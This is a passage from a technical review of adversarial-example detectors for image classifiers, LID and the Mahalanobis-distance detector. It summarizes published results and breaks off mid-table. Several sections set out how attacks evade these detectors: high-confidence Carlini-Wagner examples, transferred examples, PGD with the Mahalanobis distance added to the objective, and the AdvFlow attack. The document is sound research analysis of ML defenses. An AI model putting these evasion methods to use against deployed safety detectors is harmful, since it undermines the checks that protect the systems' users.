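The first row reproduces the strong result of Ma and colleagues. By $\kappa = 20$ the detector misses more than half of the attacks, even though it was trained on them. On MNIST it is already weaker at $\kappa = 0$, where it catches 59% of attacks. Its detection rate falls to 31% at $\kappa = 30$, then rises to 49% at $\kappa = 40$.

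The last column surprised Lu and colleagues. Mixed training gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples, yet it halved the detection rate at $\kappa = 0$ and barely helped at 30 and 40. This is probably because logistic regression has only one weight per layer. If low-confidence and high-confidence examples differ from clean images in different ways, no single set of weights suits both, and the fitted weights are a compromise that detects both poorly.

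Athalye and colleagues' detectors caught only 3% of high-confidence examples, compared with 40% here. The two results are compatible because Athalye and colleagues did not train their detectors on such examples, their attack limited the $L_\infty$ distance instead of $L_2$, and the two papers may have used different thresholds.

### Examples from another network

Attackers often have no copy of the network they want to fool. They can instead create adversarial images on a different network, and these often fool the target too. Lu and colleagues generated examples on networks from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work and tested them on the networks protected by the LID detector. They again trained the detector on the same attack and confidence setting.

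For Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged between 1.01% of the images (at $\kappa = 0$) and 17.70% (at $\kappa = 40$). These low rates are less serious than they look, because the second network still classified 96.30% of the images correctly at $\kappa = 0$ and 84.45% at $\kappa = 40$, and a detector has little reason to reject an image that the network classifies correctly.

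Lu and colleagues also report how many images the system both accepted and classified correctly, so we can calculate the detection rate for the images that fooled the second network. At $\kappa = 40$ on CIFAR-10 it was about 38%, close to the 40% for direct attacks. At $\kappa = 0$ only 3.7% of the images fooled the network, and the detector caught essentially none of them. The images it flagged were ones the network had classified correctly.

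MNIST gives the clearer test because the attack transferred much better there. At $\kappa = 40$ about 95% of the images fooled the second network, and the detector caught roughly 35% of those. About 61% of all the images got past both the classifier and the detector. At $\kappa = 0$ the detector flagged 26% of the images although only 1% fooled the network, so it also responded to many altered images that were harmless. The headline figures therefore exaggerate the failure on CIFAR-10, but LID did fail against transferred examples on MNIST.

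### Training on one attack and detecting another

The original paper also reported that a detector trained only on FGSM examples scored 93.32% AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Two later papers, each proposing a rival detector, repeated this measurement and found much lower AUROCs.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) got 71.50% on a 100-layer DenseNet and 77.53% on a 34-layer ResNet, two deeper and more accurate kinds of image classifier. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) got 66.05%. Their "bag of words" network compares parts of an image with a stored set of prototypes and uses the similarities to classify the image.

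These scores are hard to interpret without the scores LID got on the same network after training directly on Carlini-Wagner examples. The table gives both sets as percent AUROC on CIFAR-10, with the original experiment in the first row.

| Network | Trained on Carlini-Wagner | Trained on FGSM | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer convolutional network | 98.94 | 93.32 | 5.6 |
| DenseNet | 80.05 | 71.50 | 8.6 |
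| ResNet | 82.23 | 77.53 | 4.7 |
| Bag-of-words network | 93.17 | 66.05 | 27.1 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, changing the attack reduced LID's performance by about as much as in the original experiment, but LID was already a weaker detector there before the change. Lee and colleagues changed several things that could explain this. They measured LID only at the end of each block of layers, which leaves out the final class probabilities, where Ma and colleagues had found the strongest signal. They trained the regression on 10% of the test images instead of 80%, and used a different software library for the attacks. Their FGSM perturbations were also several times larger than their Carlini-Wagner perturbations, with an average $L_\infty$ distance of 0.21 to 0.25 against 0.05 to 0.08, so a detector trained on FGSM had to recognize much smaller perturbations than it had seen in training.

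LID did well on the bag-of-words network until the attack changed, which shows a real failure of transfer. Nakka and Salzmann trained these detectors only on adversarial examples that had succeeded, and they report the training attack from which each method generalized best, so 66% is a favorable figure for LID. The same experiment on MNIST gave 29.05%, meaning that the detector usually rated Carlini-Wagner images as less suspicious than clean ones. I would not rely on the MNIST figure, because the attack succeeded on just 3.9% of images, which leaves few examples to score.

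Lee and colleagues also found large drops in score on other pairs of attacks. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the detector for a ResNet scored 96.89% against BIM when trained on BIM, but 55.82% when trained on FGSM. The second score is barely better than guessing, even though the two attacks are closely related.

The original 93% may still be correct for the network on which Ma and colleagues measured it. Nakka and Salzmann used the same base architecture, and when they attacked that network directly with Carlini-Wagner and trained the detector on the same attack, LID scored about 97.5%, close to the original 98.94%. The broader claim that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties holds up much less well. A defender who relied on that claim and trained the detector on FGSM would have had good protection on one network and poor protection on the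 others.

### What the detector was responding to

Athalye and colleagues ended their analysis by asking whether a large LID is a fundamental characteristic of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their high-confidence adversarial images strongly suggest that it is a by-product, since these images fooled the classifier and had LID values that the detector could not distinguish from those of clean data.

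The default Carlini-Wagner attack could produce a high LID through its effect on the final layer. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops when two classes are almost tied, each with a probability of about 0.5. Most clean images get a probability near 1 for a single class, so they form one cluster per class. The adversarial image lies halfway between two of these clusters, at a distance of about 0.71 from both. In a minibatch of 100 images from ten classes, those two clusters hold about 20 images, which is also the number of neighbors the CIFAR-10 detector used. If all 20 distances lie between 0.70 and 0.71, the LID estimate is above 70. For a clean image with ten neighbors from its own class at a distance of 0.01 and ten from other classes at 1.41, the estimate is 0.4.

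At higher confidence this signal disappears. A lead of $\kappa$ in the logits makes the winning class $e^{\kappa}$ times as probable as its nearest rival, or about 22,000 times at $\kappa = 10$. The image then sits inside the wrong class's cluster, and its final probabilities look like those of a clean member of that class. These distances are idealized, but they match the sharp fall in Lu and colleagues' detection rates between $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 20$. They also suggest that in its best-known result LID was, at least in part, an elaborate way to detect near-ties between the classifier's top two classes.

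But stopping close to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues also tested the elastic-net attack (EAD), which extends Carlini-Wagner by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At $\kappa = 0$, the CIFAR-10 detector missed one version of EAD 57% of the time, and it did better against the same version at $\kappa = 10$. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, LID did far better against BIM-b, which goes well past the boundary, than against BIM-a, which doesn't.

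A high AUROC doesn't show that adversarial images have high LID, because the regression can give a layer a negative weight and then flag images whose LID there is unusually low. BIM-b images may well have low LID, packed more tightly into the wrong class than clean images are. Each of the five attacks produced some detectable pattern of LID values across the layers, which is a much weaker finding than high LID in all five.

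LID's performance also depends on the network. In slides at the end of their talk, Ma and colleagues answered both critiques with new CIFAR-10 experiments on networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread. LID scored 98.45% against Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 40$ and 98.82% against EAD at the same setting, where Lu and colleagues had found about 83% for both. These results are a counterexample to the claim that high confidence always defeats LID. But none of the attacks tried to evade the detector, so its resistance to an adaptive attack remains as uncertain as before.

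In the same slides they wrote that they were not proposing a perfect detection method, and they had told Athalye and colleagues privately that LID was not meant as a defense. This fits the paper's stated aim, though the paper also lists robustness to the Carlini-Wagner attack among its contributions. Athalye and colleagues tested LID as a defense anyway, because they expected readers to wonder whether it would work as one.

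## Mahalanobis distance to class-conditional Gaussians

LID assumes very little about how clean data are distributed because it uses only the distances to a few neighbors. The detector that Lee and colleagues published later in 2018 makes the much stronger assumption that the representations of each class at each layer follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). It scores an input by its distance from the center of the nearest Gaussian.

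### Gaussian classes and the softmax

A classifier's last step is the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. If $z$ is the penultimate layer's representation of an input, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top z + b_{c'})},$$

where training has set the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$.

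The same formula comes out of a different kind of classifier, one that models the data in each class and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the representations of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and a share $\beta_c$ of all inputs belongs to that class. The covariance matrix describes how widely the data spread in each direction. Here it is a tied covariance, so all classes share one matrix. The probability of class $c$ given $z$ is then proportional to $\beta_c$ times the Gaussian density at $z$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that product is

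$$\log\beta_c - \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes. The remaining terms are linear in $z$ and give exactly the softmax formula, with $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would not cancel and the formula would be quadratic in $z$.

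Lee and colleagues inferred that the representations inside a trained softmax network might also follow Gaussians with a tied covariance.

### Why the equivalence does not make the data Gaussian

Gaussian classes with a tied covariance imply a softmax posterior, but the converse does not hold. For example, if a single unit's activation $z$ is exponentially distributed in two equally common classes, with density $e^{-z}$ in the first and $2e^{-2z}$ in the second, the log-odds of the second class against the first are $\ln 2 - z$. These are linear in $z$, so a softmax fits them exactly even though neither class is Gaussian.

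More generally, the densities can have the form $p(z \mid c) \propto h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z)$ for almost any non-negative function $h$. Bayes' rule cancels $h$, as it canceled the quadratic term, and leaves a softmax. This is a problem for a detector, because $h$ largely determines which representations are common and which are rare, and training a softmax classifier gives no information about $h$.

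According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of the same form as logistic regression, the two-class case of softmax. The Gaussian model, however, makes stronger assumptions about the data. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) adds that the model's probabilities are miscalibrated when those assumptions are false. For many networks the assumptions cannot be exactly true, because a layer that sets negative numbers to zero never has negative activations, while every Gaussian puts some probability below zero.

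Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They classified test images by the nearest class mean, using the distance defined below, and compared the accuracy with that of the network's own softmax. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, the Gaussian classifier got 94.13% and the softmax 93.61%. The gap was larger, and in the softmax's favor, for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 (74.01% against 77.64%) and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet (63.32% against 68.69%).

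*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites the comparable accuracies as support for the assumptions. This support is weak because accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, and many distributions that are far from Gaussian would give similar accuracy. A detector also needs the model's estimate of how rare a representation is to be roughly correct, and accuracy does not measure this.

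### The score

Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass over the training set. With $f(x)$ for the representation of image $x$, $N_c$ training images in class $c$ and $N$ in total, the estimates are

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

The method subtracts the class mean from each training image's features and estimates a single covariance matrix from the differences across all classes. Besides matching the softmax, a shared matrix avoids having to estimate a covariance matrix from too few images. The ResNet's penultimate layer has 512 units, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a separate 512-by-512 matrix for each class would have no inverse without some further correction.

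The confidence score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

A low score marks the input as suspicious.

Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ measures each deviation against the data's own spread in that direction. Take a class in two dimensions with its mean at the origin, a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ are both at a Euclidean distance of 2. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

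$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.$$

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations away, and its density under the Gaussian model is lower than the first point's by a factor of $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800.

Lee and colleagues describe the score as measuring the log of the probability density. This is an approximation even for perfectly Gaussian data, because the density at a point is a sum over all classes and the score uses only the nearest class. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) replaces the maximum with the logarithm of the sum, and shows that the two differ by at most $\log k$ for $k$ classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. The correction seldom matters, because the squared distance of training images from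 their own class mean averages 512 in a 512-dimensional layer.

The Gaussian shape is a bigger assumption. *ConjNorm* (2024) compares the summed score with the true density on toy data, including gamma-distributed data, for which the Gaussian assumption may be inadequate.

### The full algorithm

The complete detector extends this score with a small change to the input and a weighted sum over layers. Before using it, the defender computes the class means and tied covariance at the end of every block of layers. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of values for each of its channels, so the method first averages each channel over the grid. This reduces an output with 512 channels on a 4-by-4 grid from 8,192 numbers to 512.

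For a new image $x$, the detector does the following at each of these layers $\ell$:

1. It computes the averaged representation $f_\ell(x)$ and finds the closest class $\hat c$ by Mahalanobis distance.
2. It nudges every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the representation closer to that class:
$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \,(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})\Big).$$
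3. It runs the nudged image through the network and computes the score $M_\ell$, again taking the closest class, which may have changed.

The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. Logistic regression sets the weights, as in the LID detector.

The nudge to the input is an FGSM step that raises the detector's confidence instead of the classifier's error. It helps only if it affects clean and abnormal inputs differently, so its size $\varepsilon$ has to be tuned, and Lee and colleagues tried eleven values from 0 to 0.2. Each layer has its own nudged image, so the detector needs an extra forward and backward pass per layer, which makes it considerably slower than the classifier alone.

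Lee et al. (2018) measured what each technique adds on an out-of-distribution task with no attacker, in which a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 received images from another dataset, SVHN. For comparison, the table includes ODIN, an earlier detector that perturbs the input in a similar way but scores it by the network's top softmax probability, computed from rescaled logits.

| Detector | SVHN images caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
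|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With the nudge | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| With all layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The basic score does worse than ODIN, but any one of the additions is enough to make it do better. The final figure therefore reflects the combination of the score and its additions more than the Mahalanobis distance alone. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the detector was tuned on SVHN examples. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on FGSM images instead, the detection rate fell to 75.8%.

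### Results on adversarial examples

The comparison of the Mahalanobis detector with LID on adversarial examples covers two networks and three datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent for the 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attack used in training | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Same as tested | 99.69 | 96.28 | 88.51 | 82.23 |
| Mahalanobis | Same as tested | 99.94 | 99.57 | 91.57 | 95.84 |
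| LID | FGSM | 99.69 | 95.38 | 71.86 | 77.53 |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM | 99.94 | 98.91 | 78.06 | 93.90 |

Across all the networks and datasets, the Mahalanobis detector outperformed LID in 23 of 24 comparisons when both were trained on the attack being tested, and in all 18 when both were trained on FGSM and tested on a different attack. The most striking result was on Carlini-Wagner, where training on FGSM instead lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by only two points. On SVHN with the same network, its AUROC against DeepFool fell much further, from 95.73% to 72.20%.

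The paper's introduction gives nearly the same Carlini-Wagner figures, 82.9% and 95.8%, but labels them true negative rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. Since the paper treats clean images as positives, the second figure would mean detecting 95.8% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean images. The results table and experiments section both label the figures AUROC, so the introduction is very likely mistaken. AUROC can be much higher than the detection rate, as in the out-of-distribution results above, where an AUROC of 93.92% accompanied a detection rate of only 54.51%.

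*ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, reports that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 96.2% against Carlini-Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. It caught 95% of these attacks at a 5% false positive rate but only 57% at 1%. LID did better than Mahalanobis against all three attacks on the ResNet, so the ranking of the two detectors depends on the setup.

Two groups later repeated the original experiment. Both matched the 95.84% for Carlini-Wagner on the CIFAR-10 ResNet almost exactly, but their results for transfer from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner on that network differed. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, got 94.3%, close to the original 93.90%, while Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, got 84.75%. The second group's transfer results for Carlini-Wagner on the other networks and datasets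 were within about four points of the original, so the discrepancy is mostly limited to the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

Part of the reason may be that different attacks are easiest to detect in different layers. When Craighero and colleagues scored each layer of a DenseNet separately, the middle layers detected FGSM best and the last layer detected BIM best. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the best layer varied with the dataset. Layer weights learned from FGSM can therefore work well or badly on another attack, depending on the network and the data.

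### How large were the attacks?

The paper's supplement lists the average $L_\infty$ change that each attack made. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM, 0.36 for DeepFool and 0.08 for Carlini-Wagner. Lee and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, which determines how large these changes are. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps, which is eight times the usual budget of 8/255 and easily visible.

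But image classifiers often receive normalized inputs, with each color divided by its standard deviation, roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the figures refer to normalized inputs, FGSM changed pixels by about 13 to 16 brightness steps, and Carlini-Wagner by at most four or five on average. Even then, FGSM and BIM used well over the usual perturbation budget, so the AUROC figures above 99% for those attacks are less impressive than they look, and the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool columns are more informative.

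The supplement describes the Carlini-Wagner attack without giving a confidence setting, and the paper does not report results for different settings. This was an important omission because high-confidence examples had already defeated LID.

Lee and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, which they describe in an appendix. They generated "garbage" images that looked like random noise by minimizing the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class mean, first at the penultimate layer alone and then at the end of every block. The network assigned the images to the chosen class, but the detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 test images better than LID or ODIN did. Lee and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to such attacks, but they did not test an adaptive attack that tries to hide a small change to a real photograph.

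That conclusion goes too far. A representation at a class mean would get the best possible score. If the detector still recognized the garbage images, the search probably had not got near that point at every layer. The attack's objective also ignored the nudge, which they reported was very useful for detecting these images. A real attacker would start from a photograph and try to fool the classifier and the complete detector together, and later attacks that did this evaded the detector.

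### Why does the score work?

Kamoi and Kobayashi first observed that the tied covariance is implausible. A softmax classifier compares $z$ with each class's weights by a dot product, which depends heavily on the angle between them. Classes therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin, each in its own direction, and classes stretched in different directions can't share a covariance matrix. In a network trained on MNIST with only two units in its penultimate layer, the fitted ellipses visibly failed to follow the classes. The score's ability to detect adversarial examples therefore needs another explanation.

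To find out, they split the distance into parts. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its principal components, along which the data vary independently in the sense that they have no correlation. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and $y_i$ is the input's deviation from the mean in that direction, then

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

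This sum gave 1 and 16 in the two-dimensional example. Each term averages one over the training data, so every direction contributes equally to the distance of a typical clean image, however little the data vary along it. In the ResNet's penultimate layer, nine of the 512 directions hold about 70% of the variance, so they supply about 70% of the average squared Euclidean distance but less than 2% of the average squared Mahalanobis distance.

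Kamoi and Kobayashi then tested the first nine directions and the other 503 separately. For classification, they trained a logistic regression on the chosen directions. For detection, they measured AUROC with SVHN images as the unusual inputs, using only the penultimate layer and no nudge. They also tried a simpler score that ignores classes, fits a single Gaussian to all the data and measures the distance from its mean.

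| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC, nearest class mean | AUROC, overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% | not reported |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05% | 93.94% |

Detection relies entirely on the directions that are nearly useless for telling classes apart. The nine directions that suffice for classification detect slightly worse than plain Euclidean distance, which scored 89.33%. The directions in the classification test come from data without the class means subtracted, so they correspond most closely to the last column. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the original explanation, which linked the score to the classifier's confidence in its prediction, was wrong.

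Geometry explains much of this result. Ten class means can differ from one another in at most nine directions. Once the data are rescaled to equal variance in every direction, the other 503 directions contribute the same amount to the distance from every class mean and from the overall mean. Replacing the class means with the overall mean therefore changes at most nine of the 512 terms in the distance.

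The network's prediction also depends on at most nine directions of $z$, because it is determined by the differences between ten logits. Unusual activity in the remaining directions doesn't affect the prediction, but it does increase the Mahalanobis distance. An attacker who manages to make those directions look normal can therefore keep the wrong label. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner found a similar signal in MNIST pixels, in the directions where clean digits vary least, and an attacker could easily remove it.

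The experiments in the table concern out-of-distribution images, but adversarial examples behaved similarly. FGSM images also varied more than clean ones along the low-variance directions. With the nudge and all layers included, the score without class information reached an AUROC of 95.8% against Carlini-Wagner on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, compared with 95.9% for the original. One of the exceptions was DeepFool on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of network, where dropping the class information reduced AUROC from 85.3% to 73.5%. This may be partly because the means of 100 classes can differ in up to 99 directions, although a DenseNet on the same dataset lost less than one point.

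Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to the class-free score and improved most results on out-of-distribution images, as expected if the score and the classifier's confidence are separate signals. For adversarial examples, the combination could make detection much worse. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, with the regression trained only on FGSM, adding ODIN cut AUROC against BIM from 98.1% to 9.0%. The regression had learned how FGSM affects the network's confidence, and BIM evidently affects it in the opposite way. BIM had also reversed the Bayesian uncertainty score in the earlier LID tests.

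Craighero and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of low-variance directions. They built a detector from a one-class support vector machine, which uses Euclidean distances to learn a boundary around clean data. Rescaling the representations beforehand to have equal variance in every direction raised the detector's AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 82.56% to 90.24%. This is a single test, but the rescaling changed only the weight given to different directions.

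Kamoi and Kobayashi also worked out how the nudge helps. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it moved the representations of SVHN images more than those of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the usual explanation for ODIN would suggest that it raises the confidence of clean images more than that of unusual ones. A small nudge so applied brought SVHN images closer to the class means, as intended, but a larger one overshot and pushed them away again. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average distance was still below its starting value for CIFAR-10 images but far above it for SVHN images. On some other combinations of network and dataset, the nudge did not help at all.

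The reliance on low-variance directions seems to be specific to ordinary classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained small networks on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and used characters from another dataset, EMNIST, as the unusual inputs. For an ordinary classifier, Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean scored 80.65% and Euclidean distance scored 47.48%. For two networks of the same design that had learned to classify by comparing distances between representations, Euclidean distance outperformed Mahalanobis distance by about 4 and 15 points.

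## Attacks that add the Mahalanobis distance to their objective

An attacker can lower a Mahalanobis score by following its gradient. With LID this worked badly, because the gradient treated the nearest neighbors as fixed while the attack was changing them. The Mahalanobis distance involves no neighbor search. Once the defender has fitted the class means and the covariance, they stay the same for every input, and the squared distance $D_c^2$ to class $c$ is a smooth quadratic function of the representation. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

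$$\nabla_{x'} D_c^2 = 2\,J^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x')-\hat\mu_c),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to each pixel. Backpropagation computes this product in a single backward pass. As a function of the representation, the squared distance is a bowl with one lowest point, at the class mean. The network in between is not linear, so an attack on the pixels can still get stuck, but the score itself adds no traps.

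The factor $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ also helps the attack by making the gradient steepest in the low-variance directions, which supply the detector's signal but hardly affect the predicted label. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 gives a gradient of 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second.

### The combined objective

To fool the classifier and the detector together, the attacker minimizes

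$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, D_t^2(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $L(x',t)$ is the classification loss for the wrong class $t$ that the attacker wants. Against a detector that uses several layers, the attacker adds one distance term per layer.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much priority the attack gives to a normal-looking distance over the target label. When $\lambda = 0$, this is an ordinary targeted attack. If the objective uses the distance to the nearest class mean, a large $\lambda$ can keep the image in its original class, because the nearest mean at the start is the mean of that class. Using the mean of the target class $t$ avoids this problem, because a representation close to that mean usually gets the label $t$ as well.

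### Small changes to real photographs

In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020), Joe, Hamm and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to PGD's objective and attacked Lee and colleagues' detector, using the code and pretrained CIFAR-10 ResNet that Lee and colleagues had released. They ran 1,000 steps, tried several step sizes and kept the attacker's best result. An attack succeeded if the network misclassified the image and the detector, with its threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, accepted it. They counted only images that the system had classified correctly and accepted before the attack.

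The table also gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the predicted classes. In the untargeted attacks, any wrong label would do.

| Limit on the change | Success, targeted | AUROC, targeted | Success, untargeted | AUROC, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ of 0.03 | 98% | 6 | 100% | 0 |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.06 | 95% | 37 | 100% | 0 |
| $L_2$ of 1.0 | 99% | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 values changed | 66% | 78 | 76% | 64 |

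The detector gave almost no protection in the first row, where the budget is close to the usual 8/255. For comparison, an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence predictions let through 15% of targeted and 44% of untargeted attacks of the same size. The Mahalanobis detector did somewhat better when the attacker could change only 20 of the 3,072 values, although most of those attacks still succeeded.

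Joe and colleagues were proposing a rival detector, so they had a reason to make the Mahalanobis detector look bad, but their successful evasion still counts as evidence against it. LID did about as badly in their tests, but those results are harder to use because they attacked the raw LID score without the trained regression that normally combines the layers.

Attacks also often succeeded without access to the network's parameters. Adversarial examples made on a separate network, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, fooled both the classifier and the detector 78% of the time. Another attack, which estimates gradients from the system's outputs, succeeded on 93% of images at a limit of 0.06.

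An attack is less dependable against the Mahalanobis detector when it imitates a statistic other than the Mahalanobis distance. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) tested several attacks, including one that imitates the labels of an image's clean neighbors instead of its distance to a class mean. The Mahalanobis detector did well in some of these tests and failed in others. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a noise-based detector for medical scans, describes the Mahalanobis detector as good against typical attacks but vulnerable to adaptive ones.

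### Borji's test on unrecognizable images

The most detailed study of the weight $\lambda$ is *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), which makes large, clearly visible changes to images while keeping the network's correct label. These images are the reverse of the adversarial examples discussed so far, so an attack succeeds when the label stays the same. The main tests changed CIFAR-10 images by an $L_2$ distance of about 12, or about 55 brightness steps per color value if spread evenly. In a pilot with five people, participants recognized only 9% of the images changed by this amount, while a ResNet-18 labeled all of them correctly with confidence close to 1.

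A Mahalanobis detector on the penultimate layer flagged 100% of these images at a 5% false positive rate when the attack was not adapted to the detector. It also caught 98% of ordinary PGD examples and 70% of SVHN images. A detector using the network's top softmax probability caught none of the unrecognizable images or PGD examples, so the Mahalanobis distance captured information absent from the network's confidence.

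Borji then added the distance to the attack's objective, keeping the change as large as before.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Images that kept their label | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

If the penalty uses the squared distance, it dominates the classification loss even at a weight of 0.001. A typical clean image has a squared distance of about 512 in a 512-unit layer, so the penalty contributes about 0.5, whereas the classification loss is only 0.01 when the network gives the right class a probability of 99%. At much higher weights, the penalty overwhelms the rest of the attack, and the label is preserved about as often as expected by chance with ten classes.

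Lee and colleagues had argued that access to their detector's means and covariance was not a mild assumption, because computing them requires information about the training data. Borji tested this by fitting a second detector on separate data and not using it in the attack. The second detector's detection rate also fell from 100% to 0% at a weight of 0.001. The attacker needs the network and some similar data, but not the defender's exact estimates.

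He also tested a version of the detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and the attack on the penultimate layer with $\lambda = 0.01$ also reduced its detection rate to 0%. A detector on an earlier layer still detected 22% of the images, but adding that layer to the objective reduced this to 0% too, and every image kept its label.

The version with separate covariance matrices at first seemed to resist the attack, flagging 100% of the adapted images at every weight. But Borji had set its threshold on the same data used to fit it, and it also flagged 77% of fresh clean images. Once he set the threshold on held-out data, the apparent robustness disappeared.

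Adversarial training of the network didn't stop the attack either. On a ResNet-18 that classified 45% of PGD examples correctly, a weight of 0.001 on the Mahalanobis distance again reduced detection from 100% to 0% without losing any labels.

The last check used a small vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The detector was much weaker here even before the attack adapted to it. It caught 43% of the images altered by the amount used in the main test, and at most 50% of those altered more. A weight of 0.001 reduced the 43% to zero with every label intact, but the choice of weight mattered more than on the ResNet. At a weight of 0.02, only 66% of the images kept their label, compared with 99% on the ResNet.

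This attacker's task was easier than usual in some respects. He wants the correct label, so the loss and the distance both favor the original class, and he can change the input by any amount. The results of Joe and colleagues are therefore better evidence about adversarial examples with small changes. Borji adds evidence that evasion takes little effort and little knowledge of the detector.

### AdvFlow: making the changes look like data

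A black-box attacker sees only a network's outputs and can't backpropagate through it. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) evaded detectors in this setting without putting any detector's score in the objective. It used a normalizing flow trained only on clean images. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that converts Gaussian noise into images and back.

The attack first runs the flow backward to find the noise vector for the original image. It then samples nearby vectors, turns them into images with the flow, clips those images to the perturbation budget and queries the classifier. It uses the classifier's outputs to estimate which way to shift the center of the samples to make errors more likely, shifts it, and repeats. Because the flow generates each candidate, the changes tend to follow the structure of the image instead of looking like noise.

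Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with a version whose flow had random weights and with NATTACK, a similar method that samples its changes without a flow. They trained each detector on examples from the attack it was tested against. The table gives AUROC in percent on a 34-layer ResNet.

| Dataset | Detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, random flow | AdvFlow, trained flow |
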